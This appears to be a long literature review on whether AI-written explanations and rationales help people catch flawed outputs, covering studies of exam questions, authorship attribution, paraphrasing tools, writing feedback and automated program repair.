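Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said it had not helped, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers but judged 66.7% correctly. One-sided explanations got the best ratings for showing how the model had reached its answer, with 83% of responses favourable, even though a different model had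 written them afterwards, so participants were treating plausible explanations as faithful ones.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

The task can matter as much as the format. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered on their own, then saw the model's choice, then saw an explanation of it, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's choice, but the explanation didn't improve it further (48.8%). The explanation did make them more confident: on a scale of 1 to 5, confidence was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the model's choice and 3.81 after the explanation.

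Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote some of those explanations, and others were heat maps of the parts of the image that had influenced a different model. A second experiment, with 100 students, tested the two kinds separately, and neither significantly improved accuracy over the model's choice alone.

A third experiment used ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each question was about the logic of a short argument. ChatGPT-5 answered them, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its answers were right and four were wrong. Each condition had 20 students.

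| What came with the answer | Accepted when correct (H) | Corrected when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the model's explanations raised the students' accuracy by 24 points, to well above the 60% the model scored alone. The students used more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. The correction rate can be lower than 1 − F, because a student could reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. F is therefore unknown, but with ChatGPT-5's explanations it was at most 52.5%, so d′ was at least 1.17.

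Explanations helped with the LSAT questions and not with the puzzles, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the possible causes. One task was verbal and the other visual, and the two also differed in which model wrote the explanations and what the researchers asked it for. For the puzzles, they told Claude to explain the best choice in three or four lines. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a short explanation of every option and how it related to the argument, together with its confidence in each, so a student could compare the options instead of reading the case for only one. Claude also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, and the researchers had to put the counts into its prompt.

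### Longer explanations and explanations of style

If the content of an explanation matters, its length alone should not. Yet people do respond to length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely it was that a model's answer was right. They scored these estimates with the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. If impressions follow the two bell curves described above,

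> d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

People who saw the models' default explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60 (a d′ of between 0.3 and 0.4). The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78 (a d′ of about 1). The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations.

The researchers then varied the length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest versions gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the single sentences. Matching the wording to the model's own confidence did help, so that people read "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low. The models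 were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, but there is no obvious reason why longer explanations would have stopped making readers more confident.

Confidence rose similarly in the experiment closest to prose editing. In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025) gave 95 people a short post and two writing samples on the same topic and asked which author had written the post. After choosing, participants saw a model's guess, which was wrong half the time, and could change their answer. One group saw only the guess. A second also read a rationale about stylistic similarities, such as punctuation and word choice. A third also saw the post rewritten in each author's style, and a fourth saw both the rationale and the rewrites.

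No type of explanation improved accuracy, but confidence rose in every group, most of all in the two that read stylistic rationales. Accuracy fell in every group when the model was wrong. Bao and colleagues also counted how often people with a wrong first answer switched to the model's right one, and how often people with a right first answer kept it when the model disagreed. On this more detailed measure, showing people what a style looks like was more useful than describing it. Rewrites alone supported better decisions, while rewrites with rationales led to more overreliance.

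An earlier paper, *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024), is more positive about explanations for the same kind of task. In its study, agreement between people rose from 0.03 without explanations to 0.45 with them. This shows that the explanations influenced people, but higher agreement alone isn't evidence of better judgement, because agreement would also rise if everyone followed the same bad explanation.

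### Whether the reader can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper proposes this as the reason explanations help in some experiments and not in others.

Their main example is an AI that claims there is a way through a maze. Someone who sees only the claim has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. By contrast, suppose an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the phrases that influenced that label most. The highlighted praise may be real even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader still has to read the whole review to check the label, but may skip it because of the highlights.

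Suppose a maze has three exits and an AI has to say which is nearest. Showing a path to one exit doesn't prove the answer, because another exit might be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Most rationales for edits have the same problem. "More concise and direct" describes a strength of the new sentence, but the writer needs to know whether it is better than the old one, which also depends on the old one's strengths.

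A rationale can also help users confirm that an edit is good without helping them establish that one is bad. A silly rationale doesn't prove that the edit is bad, just as a path drawn through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. For a single decision of this kind, it matters little whether the rationale faithfully describes how the AI arrived at the edit, since a user can check a path through a maze without knowing how the AI found it.

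Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier research. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI help did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with AI help did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without explanations. The pattern is impressive, although Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

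The newer experiments are a fairer test of whether explanations help when readers can use them to check an answer, and most of the results fit that idea. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources, which people can use to verify an answer, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones more than explanations did. When an explanation contradicts itself, the reader can catch an error with simple arithmetic. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check ChatGPT-5's comments on each option against the question. A rationale based on style offers no comparable check on who wrote a text, since two authors may both like semicolons. Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments lacked the specialist knowledge to check the explanations, whatever their length.

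Another experiment suggests that explanations add little when people can check the evidence directly. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They could click to open two documents with the relevant evidence in the same window.

| What came with the verdict and evidence | H | F | d′ | c |
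|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

Discrimination was nearly the same in all three groups, and Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of the explanations on how often people used the verdict. But the explanations did lead people to read less. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. People seem to have used the explanations as a partial substitute for the evidence. Everyone had access to the evidence, though, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

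The visual puzzle result fits the argument less well. These puzzles seem similar to mazes, in that a rule such as "each row adds one shape" is hard to find but easy to check once someone states it. Explanations should therefore have helped, but they didn't. Perhaps Claude's explanations were too poor, or matching their sentences to the shapes took too much effort.

Palod and colleagues' result also fits awkwardly with Fok and Weld's argument. They chose participants and problems so that people could not verify the answers, yet discrimination was higher with every kind of explanation than with none. This may be due to chance, or someone who can't solve an integral may still be able to spot a false step in the solution. Fok and Weld allow for the second possibility, since they treat verification as a matter of degree. But if researchers count every success as partial verification after the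 fact, no result could refute the argument. To test it properly, they would have to rate how checkable each explanation is before they run the experiment.

Fok and Weld's table includes an earlier experiment on logical reasoning, and they classed its explanations as not allowing verification. If that applied to logical reasoning in general, Cohen and colleagues' LSAT result would count against Fok and Weld's argument. The result supports their argument only if the option-by-option format made the answers checkable, which nobody has tested separately.

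People who can verify an answer don't always do so. More than 60% of participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source, while only three of the 208 participants in Warren and colleagues' study never opened a document. The argument is about what an explanation makes possible, so predicting what real users will do also requires accounting for effort.

### Which edits resemble which tasks

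None of these people were editing text, so applying the results to rewrites means asking what a reader would need in order to judge each kind of edit.

| Edit | Most similar task | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| A grammar correction, or a fix for a contradiction within the draft | LSAT questions | The text on the page and some knowledge of the rule |
| A new figure or citation, or a stronger factual claim | Factual questions and fact-checking | A source outside the draft |
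| A change to a proof or to unfamiliar code | Exam problems | Enough skill to follow each step |
| A new order for a long document | Visual puzzles | A picture of the whole structure, which words convey poorly |
| A change of tone or rhythm | Authorship attribution | A feel for style, often with no agreed answer |

Rationales should be most useful for edits like those in the first row, if the rationales point to the words that determine whether the edit is right. The results of Bao and colleagues suggest that a rationale for a change of tone would mostly make the writer more confident. Both predictions are made by analogy, and only studies of people revising text can confirm them.

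One edit can belong to several rows. Deleting "may" strengthens a factual claim, but a writer who reads the rationale "More concise and direct" may treat the edit as a matter of style and judge it by how it sounds. The new sentence does sound better, so the writer accepts it without checking whether the stronger claim is true.

Rejecting an edit also differs from rejecting an answer in Kim and colleagues' study, where participants had to choose between two answers and rejecting Theta's meant choosing the other. A writer who rejects an edit keeps the original sentence, which may have been fine already. In that respect, editing is more like Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the alternative was to do more research.

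Finally, the experiments used far more wrong outputs than a good writing assistant would produce. Suppose that 90 of an assistant's next 100 edits are sound and 10 are flawed, and that writers accept them at the rates Kim and colleagues measured without sources. Adding rationales would lead writers to accept about 10 more sound edits (11 percentage points of 90) and about half a flawed one (4.6 percentage points of 10). A general tendency to accept edits, which looks like a fault when half of the outputs are wrong, would then add about 20 good edits for every bad one. That trade-off is good if the edits only trim spare words, but poor if the bad edit puts an unsupported medical claim into print.

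## What writers gain from rationales for rewrites

In a few studies, people revised their own emails, essays and letters with help from a model or a co-writer. This task is closer to revising the drug sentence than answering exam questions is. None of the studies below measured how often people accepted sound and flawed rewrites with and without a rationale. They mostly recorded which explanations people used and what people thought of them.

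### Writers who could not judge a paraphrase

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers*, interviewed 15 people who often wrote emails in English as a second language. Tools such as Wordtune and QuillBot gave them several paraphrases of a sentence, usually without explanation, and many interviewees could not confidently choose between them.

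Some of their doubts were about tone. One person could not tell whether a grammatically correct question to an adviser sounded polite or rude. Others worried about meaning. One feared that a boss might read "apply for leave" as an intention to quit, and had stopped using Wordtune because "I have no clue which one is the winner".

Eight of the 15 writers looked for similar wording by human authors in dictionaries, collections of example sentences, research papers and YouTube lessons. Two compared the number of Google results for different phrases. Three asked native speakers or paid for proofreading when a text was important. Seven had given up on fully satisfactory results.

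The paper attributes the difficulty largely to the lack of explanations, but the interviews support a weaker conclusion. Only four people were wary of suggestions because they didn't know the reason for them, and four valued written explanations, mainly Grammarly's. People with better English found it easier to choose without an explanation. One of them wrote about eight emails a day, read many more from native speakers, and knew which expressions were common. The others lacked that knowledge, but an explanation or a good example sentence could supply some of it.

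### A paraphrasing tool with explanations

Members of the same team then built a tool that offered explanations along with other aids. Kim, Le and colleagues (2024) tested it in *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases* with 22 Korean-speaking university students, whose English ranged from elementary to upper intermediate. Each student wrote an email for a situation such as asking a professor to correct a grade. When they selected some text and pressed a key, GPT-3 suggested four paraphrases. Five buttons showed a quality score, a Korean translation, an explanation, example sentences from published texts, and a chart of how common a phrase was.

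GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations. It had to compare the paraphrase's tone with the original's and describe where the paraphrase would be appropriate, in fewer than 40 words. According to one sample answer in its prompt, "resolve to" sounds more determined than "decide to" and suits a writer who wants to stress a commitment. According to another, "Glad to meet you" has the same tone as "Nice to meet you".

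Unlike Tiptap's sample prompt, this one doesn't assume that the new version is better. It also gives writers an explanation they can check against their own situation. For the drug sentence, the explanation might be "More confident, and suitable for a well-established finding". A writer whose evidence was one small trial would then have a reason to keep "may".

But the prompt doesn't cover changes in meaning. One student wrote "I just realized that I did not apply for the dorm" and accepted a paraphrase about missing the deadline. The paraphrase makes a different claim, although it was true in the situation the student had been given. A note only about tone might not have drawn attention to the change.

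Students used at least one aid in 193 of the 258 times they asked for paraphrases. On average, they opened the translation in 56% of cases, the score in 46%, the explanation in 37%, the frequency chart in 11% and the example sentences in 8%. Students with weaker English used more aids, averaging 2.4 at elementary level and 1.2 at upper-intermediate level.

Most students chose in two steps. They first used the score and the translation to discard weak suggestions, often within seconds. They opened explanations mainly in the second step, when they examined the few suggestions left. They were therefore likely to discard a good paraphrase with a low score before reading its explanation. Some students who were still undecided then went back to the score.

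The score was not well suited to this because it rewarded paraphrases for using different words and sentence structures as well as for keeping the original meaning. One student believed that it reflected "correctness" and kept paraphrasing sentences until they scored above 90. Some of those points may have come just from moving further from the previous wording.

Another student read the explanations to find out why a suggestion had scored highly. But a separate program calculated the score, and GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from the two sentences alone. The student was mistaking a plausible comparison of the sentences for an account of how the score was calculated.

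Many students trusted the aids more than themselves. One reasoned that "AI probably has a better understanding of English than I do". For someone with elementary English, that is a sensible reason to trust the model's grammar, but a worse reason to let it decide what an email should say, since only the writer knows what they mean. Having several aids may reduce this deference. The same student relied on the score when it was the only aid, but felt more in control with all five.

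The researchers also measured sentence quality before and after paraphrasing. One program counted grammatical errors and another scored fluency, where a higher score is better.

| Aids used | Sentences | Errors per sentence, before and after | Fluency, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 100 | 0.44, then 0.13 | 67.6, then 93.7 |
| None | 12 | 0.25, then 0.18 | 89.2, then 84.6 |

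The sentences improved more when students used the aids, but this can't show that explanations led to better choices. Students decided when to open an aid, and they tended to do so for sentences that started out worse and had more room to improve. Only 12 sentences are available for comparison. Even if all the sentences were independent, the nine-point difference in final fluency would be less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The top row also combines all five aids, so some of those students may never have opened an explanation. Neither program checked whether the sentence still meant what the student intended.

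In a separate exercise, students chose paraphrases with one aid at a time and rated their agreement that they would have chosen differently without it. Explanations scored highest, at 3.2 out of 5, which is close to neutral. Even if an explanation changed a student's choice, the new choice was not necessarily better.

Students trusted the example sentences most (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for explanations and 3.4 for the score) but used them least. The examples took time to read, and students had to draw their own conclusions from them. One student said, "It's just not telling me the answer." Explanations were quicker to use because they gave a conclusion, but this also made it easier for students to accept the conclusion without checking it.

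### Reasons from a human co-writer

Park and Lee (2023), in *Why "why"?*, isolated the effect of reasons much better, although people, not a language model, wrote both the edits and the reasons. They randomly paired 40 people. One person in each pair drafted two short essays, on whether governments should focus on today's problems and whether major cities are the key to understanding a society. The other edited both drafts and gave a reason for every change. The researchers then removed the reasons from one essay, chosen at random, and returned both essays to the writer to finish.

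First authors believed they were working with two different editors, but they were comparing the same editor with and without reasons. Differences in skill or friendliness between editors therefore could not explain the results. To remove the reason in one case, the researchers cut the editor's "Rephrasing the ideas so as to connect them to the thesis statement" to "Rephrasing the ideas".

The 20 first authors rated both collaborations in a survey, on measures including the editor's expertise, how comfortable they felt receiving the feedback, how effective the collaboration was and how much of the editor's input they had used. The only statistically significant difference was in how much the editors had used comments. The first authors felt that the editor who gave reasons had used comments as much as they wished, and that the editor who gave none had used them too little. The researchers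 had cut text from that editor's comments, so the first authors may only have noticed that there was less to read.

The amount of input that authors said they had used, which is the result most relevant to acceptance, did not differ significantly. That doesn't prove that reasons had no effect, because a study with 20 pairs could easily miss a moderate one. The survey also did not distinguish good edits from bad ones, so authors might have accepted different edits without accepting more.

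Interviews with 11 of the first authors seem much more favourable. Seven preferred the editor who gave reasons, two preferred the other and two had no clear preference. Eight found the editor who gave reasons more communicative. After the researchers revealed which essay had come with reasons, all 11 agreed that giving reasons helps people write together.

The contrast with the survey is smaller than it looks. If the nine people with a preference had chosen by coin toss, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would happen about 18% of the time. The unanimous answer came after the interviewer had revealed that the study was about reasons, and few people would then say that reasons are useless. One interviewee thought the researchers had mixed up the two essays and wanted to work again with the editor whose reasons the researchers had removed, but still called giving reasons "very helpful".

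Eight of the 11 also thought the essay with reasons was better written. But when they explained their choice, six said they liked the topic or found it easy, and only four mentioned the reasons. So their preference is weak evidence that reasons improved the writing.

Writers' comments on individual decisions are more informative. One author said that knowing the purpose of a structural change let them reject it if they didn't share that purpose. In this way, a rationale could help writers distinguish the edits they want from those they don't. Another author felt able to "just accept all the changes" from the editor who gave reasons. A third thought they might have accepted edits they rejected in earlier projects if they had understood the reasons. So the same kind of comment could help one writer be selective and lead another to accept everything.

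All three of these writers could sincerely say that rationales help, so a developer who asks users only whether explanations are helpful can't tell these cases apart. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted more answers but judged them less accurately when they said a reasoning trace had helped them. Users' opinions are good evidence about satisfaction and can suggest how a rationale might work, but they can't replace separate counts of the sound and flawed edits that people accept.

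Some of the benefits people described also depend on the editor being human. They saw the editor who gave reasons as more considerate, dedicated and mature, partly because explaining takes effort. One person inferred expertise from the editor's ability to explain a change. A language model can produce a reason for any edit with almost no effort, so its rationale is no evidence of care and little evidence of expertise. Readers may still respond to it as they would to a thoughtful colleague's explanation.

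Reasons also took time to write and read. Several participants considered them unnecessary for spelling and grammar, but wanted them for deeper changes. One was happy to approve small tracked changes without comments and found long comments more work. A writing assistant can write the reasons for people, but users still have to spend time reading them.

### Explaining how the assistant works

A tool can also explain itself in general, without commenting on particular edits. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people catch mistakes. They studied people's mental models, or how people understand what a system does and how it works.

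The 48 participants had little experience with AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that gave the same instructions and also explained how the system worked, including how a language model produced suggestions, how the program filtered them and how the user's text influenced them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever they asked for help, the assistant offered up to five continuations of their text. The researchers arranged for two of every five to contain a grammar or spelling mistake.

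People who knew how the system worked had more errors per word in their finished letters, by Grammarly's count, although the researchers had expected fewer. The difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation. This group also accepted more flawed suggestions per word. They found the assistant somewhat easier to use, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

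Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. One member of the better-informed group was confident they could use the good suggestions and dismiss the bad ones. But the two groups did not differ in how often they asked for suggestions, how many they accepted overall or how much they edited them. Reviewers rated both groups' letters as equally relevant, clear and suitable in tone.

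The main study's result does not establish that such explanations do harm. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions the better-informed group accepted contained mistakes, compared with 22% in the other group. In the main study, only 10 of the 24 better-informed participants were native English speakers, compared with 16 of the 24 others. Further tests found no sign that this difference explained the result, but a sample this small could hide an effect.

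The statistical evidence is also modest. The researchers used a one-sided test, which is meant to detect a difference in the predicted direction, and the difference went the other way. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.025, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. But this was one of more than a dozen comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests in their exploratory analysis of flawed suggestions.

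The study is better evidence that understanding a system doesn't automatically make people more careful. Knowing that a program filters a model's suggestions doesn't help people spot a misspelled word, and might lead them to assume the program has already removed the mistakes. The longer video's listed topics did not include how often the suggestions were wrong. A warning that two in five contained an error would have been shorter than the video and probably more useful.

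The same applies to rewrites. The writer of the drug sentence would know what to look for in every edit after reading "This assistant often removes words such as 'may' from medical claims." Reading "This assistant predicts likely wording from your text" wouldn't help, though it is true of many assistants. A rationale for one edit can identify the word that changed, while a general explanation can describe a pattern that no single edit reveals. The experiment did not compare these two kinds of explanation, and its participants chose new sentences rather than judging changes to existing ones.

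### Corrections with and without a rule

A rationale might also help people write better on their own. Fourteen of the 22 students who used the paraphrasing tool expected to learn from its aids, but the researchers did not test whether they learned anything. Better evidence comes from language teaching, where researchers have long studied whether explaining the rule behind a correction helps learners.

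In *The comparative effect of direct written corrective feedback and metalinguistic explanation*, Shintani and Ellis (2013) studied how 39 lower-intermediate learners of English used the indefinite article ("a" or "an"). Some learners received corrections of the article errors in their own writing. Others received only a handout explaining the rule and had to apply it to their text themselves. The learners revised their first text and later wrote new ones.

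The corrections had no effect on how accurately learners used the article. The handout improved their accuracy in a new text written immediately afterwards, but not in another text two weeks later. In interviews, learners who had received the handout were aware of the rule, while those who had received corrections were not.

Shintani and Ellis distinguish explicit knowledge, such as a rule a learner can consciously apply, from implicit knowledge, which a fluent speaker uses without thinking. They conclude that the handout gave learners explicit knowledge that soon faded, and probably no implicit knowledge. They also suggest that learners think more when they use a rule to find their own errors than when they receive a ready-made correction. If so, a rationale beside a finished edit might teach less than the handout did, because the writer can click Accept without finding or fixing anything.

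Writing assistants normally supply both an edit and the reason for it, so studies that compare corrections alone with corrections plus an explanation are more relevant to rationales than studies of explanations alone. *The effect of two forms of computer-automated metalinguistic corrective feedback* (2019) notes that most studies add explanations to other feedback in this way and therefore can't measure the effect of explanations alone.

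In *Direct Written Corrective Feedback, Learner Differences, and the Acquisition of Second Language Article Use*, Stefanou and Révész (2015) randomly assigned 89 Greek learners of English to receive corrections, corrections with comments on the rule, or neither. Learners who received corrections used articles better afterwards than those who did not, but the comments brought no clear extra benefit.

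Tyson (2021), in a university course presentation, compares these two studies with earlier ones by Sheen (2007), Bitchener (2008), and Bitchener and Knoch (2010).

| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| Sheen | Corrections with an explanation worked better than corrections alone on a delayed test |
| Bitchener | Corrections alone worked better than corrections with a written explanation, as did corrections with both written and spoken feedback |
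| Bitchener and Knoch | Corrections worked better than no feedback, with no difference between the types of feedback |
| Shintani and Ellis | The rule helped at first but not later, and corrections had no effect |
| Stefanou and Révész | Corrections helped, with no clear benefit from adding comments on the rule |

Only Sheen's result clearly favours adding an explanation to a correction. Bitchener's is hard to interpret, because it would be odd if written explanations did harm but written and spoken feedback together did not. Differences between the groups of learners might partly explain this pattern. The results suggest that a written rule adds little to a correction, or that its benefit depends on conditions these experiments did not identify.

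Another experiment, *Direct and indirect metalinguistic feedback*, gave one class corrections and another class hints about the rule. Over four essays, the classes did not differ significantly in how accurately they used articles overall. The researchers used existing classes instead of assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes could have hidden an effect.

Reviews that combine many studies have mostly addressed other questions. Brown, in *The Relationship between Metalinguistic Knowledge, Error Type, and Explicitness*, reports that recent ones suggest supplying the correct form works better than only marking where an error is. That supports showing writers an edit but leaves open whether they also need a reason. Truscott, in *The effectiveness of error correction*, argues that even corrections themselves are ineffective in studies that use realistic teaching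 conditions and measure the main goals of language teaching.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as learning. Students often fix their errors when they revise a corrected text, but they may only be copying the corrections. A new piece of writing is a better test, especially if it is written weeks later. By the same standard, the fact that users accept most of a writing assistant's suggestions is not evidence that they have learned anything.

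These results may not carry over well to rewrites. Many of the experiments concern English articles ("a" and "the"), which researchers chose because they can correct that one feature and then look for it in new writing. A writing assistant may correct punctuation, word choice and sentence structure at once. Shintani and Ellis cite a study in which feedback became less effective as teachers corrected more features. If rationales work the same way, many notes on different problems might teach less than several notes on one recurring problem.

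Style advice also has more exceptions than the rules these learners studied, such as "use 'an' before a vowel sound", which is usually right. Someone who learns from the drug sentence to remove "may" will sometimes be wrong, and will overstate more claims if they remember the lesson well.

Park and Lee cite a study by Gielen and colleagues in which secondary school students did better on writing assignments when classmates gave reasons for their comments. Giving reasons mattered more than whether the comments were accurate, perhaps because a reason makes the student think about the text even if the comment is wrong. A model's rationale could have the same effect if the writer considers it, but less so if the writer has already accepted the edit.

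### Explanations from machines and later writing

Researchers studying machine-written explanations have mostly asked learners whether the explanations are helpful. *Enhancing Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Explanations* (Fei, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduced EXPECT, a collection of about 21,000 corrections. People labelled each correction with an error type and, where possible, the words in the sentence that made the correction necessary. In "I enjoy study accounting", for example, "study" should be "studying" because of "enjoy". A beginner who saw only the correction might think the "-ing" in "accounting" was the reason, and learn a false rule.

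The researchers trained a model to produce these labels, then asked five second-language learners to judge its explanations for two sets of corrections, 500 by teachers and 501 by a grammar correction system. The learners judged 87.9% of the explanations helpful in one set and 84.5% in the other. About one correction in six had no explanation.

The paper concludes that such explanations can help learners decide whether to accept a correction, but the learners made no such decisions. Half of the corrections came from teachers, so most of those were presumably right. The five learners were linguistics students, who are more likely than most people to understand a label such as "gerund" and find it useful.

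The ratings may not have been very sensitive to mistakes either. On one measure of how well the model identified error types and the words behind them, its score fell from about 68 with teachers' corrections to 60 with automatic corrections, but the share of explanations that learners found helpful differed by only 3.4 percentage points. The measures are not directly comparable, and an explanation can be helpful even if it misses a word. But machine explanations of grammar still sometimes get rules wrong, and learners who are still studying a rule can have trouble noticing.

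*When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025) followed students' work further, into their final assessments. Korean-speaking school students used a language model in English classes to help build sentences, often from a mixture of Korean and English. They produced 632 sentences with its help during one semester and copied 309 word for word into their final essays. Of those, 82.3% were grammatically correct.

In the final written assessments, high-performing students correctly used 65.8% of the sentences they had built with the model, compared with 37.8% for middle performers and 14.0% for low performers. The model's help made low performers' classwork look much better than what they could later reproduce, since 86.2% of the sentences they had built with it were grammatical.

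This tests whether students retained particular sentences, not whether they could apply a rule to new ones. It also did not compare students with and without explanations, so it can't show whether rationales would have narrowed the gap. The weakest students had the most to gain from an explanation, but they may also have had the most trouble understanding one written in English.

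## Ways to present an edit so that its reader checks it

Readers may accept an edit after reading only its rationale. Designers have tried to prevent this by showing evidence with the edit, flagging edits that need checking, and making readers do some work before they accept. Most tests of these methods involved code, emails or student essays, and few counted both the good and the bad edits that people accepted.

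### Evidence from running the program

A programmer can check a suggested fix by running the program. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, built a tool that experiments on the program before it writes a fix, and shows programmers the results. The tool, AutoSD, starts from a faulty function and a test that the function fails. It then works through these steps:

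1. A language model writes a hypothesis about the bug, a prediction that follows from it, and an experiment to test the prediction.
2. A debugger, which can pause a program and inspect its values, runs the experiment. This might mean printing a value at a certain line, or changing the code and running the failing test again.
3. The model reads the result and marks the hypothesis as supported, rejected or undecided.
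4. The model either tries another hypothesis or writes the patch (the suggested fix). It gets at most three rounds.

The programmer sees a one-line summary of each hypothesis, coloured by its verdict, and can click on it to read the full log. One patch in the study made the program convert some text to lower case, which looks arbitrary on its own. The log showed that the capital letter in a header spelled "Chunked" had caused the bug. Three quarters of the people who rated this log found it helpful.

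Part of the log comes from the debugger, so the model cannot make it up. Kang and colleagues measured how much this matters by having the model invent the results of its own experiments. The share of attempts that produced a patch that passed the tests fell from 73% to 63%. The model could also signal that it had found enough information to fix the bug. Patches that followed this signal were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass than the others when the results were real, but 11 points less likely when the results were invented.

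The model writes the log before the patch, so the log is not a post-hoc rationale. But even an accurate log may record an investigation that made little difference to the fix. The same model did about as well when it wrote a patch immediately, with no experiments. It fixed 177 of 200 small bugs this way, compared with 187 for AutoSD. On two sets of real bugs, it fixed 87 and 110, compared with 76 and 113 for AutoSD. AutoSD also deletes rejected hypotheses from the prompt before the model writes the patch, although the programmer can still read them.

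Fourteen students and six professional developers took part in a study of whether the logs help. Each reviewed six of 12 patches and saw the log for three of those six. All 12 patches passed the test that had exposed the bug, but four were wrong. Judgements were more accurate with the log for seven patches and less accurate for two, and people took about the same time with or without it.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. About ten people reviewed each patch, so each comparison is between roughly five people who had the log and five who didn't. A split of seven to two could also easily be due to chance. The results were best on real bugs, where accuracy improved for five of the six patches. Those five included both incorrect patches, so the logs didn't just make people more likely to accept a patch.

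One of those wrong patches had a very poor log. AutoSD had tried to pause the program at a line that never ran, so its experiment produced no result, and the model then began attributing the failure to the test. Only 16% of readers found this log helpful, but people who saw it judged the patch more accurately than people who didn't, because they could see that no evidence supported the patch. A smoother log might have made their judgments less accurate.

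Accuracy was lower for two of the patches. For one, the people who answered incorrectly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. For the other, the log made people more cautious, and they answered that they needed more information.

More than half of the students were satisfied with the logs, but only one of the six professionals was. Some professionals wanted the log to refer to the program's specification, which describes what the program is supposed to do. Without that, they said, they would have to verify the log itself, and even then it would be of limited value. They also found the logs too wordy and wanted them inside the software they already used. An experiment can show why a test failed, but someone still has to know what the program is for. The need for a specification therefore applies to prose as well, since a writer has to know what a sentence is for.

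### Patches without explanations, and explanations without evidence

An earlier experiment, *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019), shows how programmers cope with unexplained patches. It gave 12 doctoral students two bugs to fix in unfamiliar C programs, and all of them knew which line was faulty. Half also received five patches for each bug. All five passed the tests, but only one was correct.

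With or without patches, people produced about the same number of correct fixes and took about as long to submit their first attempt. People with patches submitted 12 fixes, seven of which were unaltered copies of a patch, usually a wrong one. On average, they spent only 21% of their time looking at the patches. They spent most of the rest on the original code, the tests and the notes about the bug, trying to understand what the program was doing.

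Participants also avoided large changes. For one of the bugs, the correct patch disabled a whole section of code, and participants spent about 3% of their time on patches of that kind. A short reason for the deletion might have led them to consider it, but nobody in the experiment received reasons, so we can't tell whether reasons would have helped them choose better. Cambronero and colleagues suggested showing programmers how each patch changes the values in the running program, which is close to what AutoSD later did. The two experiments are hard to compare, because AutoSD's users judged a single patch and did not have to write one.

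An explanation can also add to a reviewer's work. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), experts with 3 to 5 years' experience labelled 1,756 explanations that language models had written for their own repairs, and found 69.3% incorrect. The labelling took 178 hours, or about six minutes per explanation, even though the experts could see a human developer's fix. A reviewer without a correct fix for comparison might do better to spend that time checking the patch itself.

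*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well programmers judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true at that point in a program. Its title summarizes the main result. The assertions came with comments that were correct, incorrect, under-specified or over-specified. Most experiments compare an explanation with none, or a correct one with an incorrect one. An under-specified comment is closer to an edit rationale such as "More concise and direct", which is true but incomplete.

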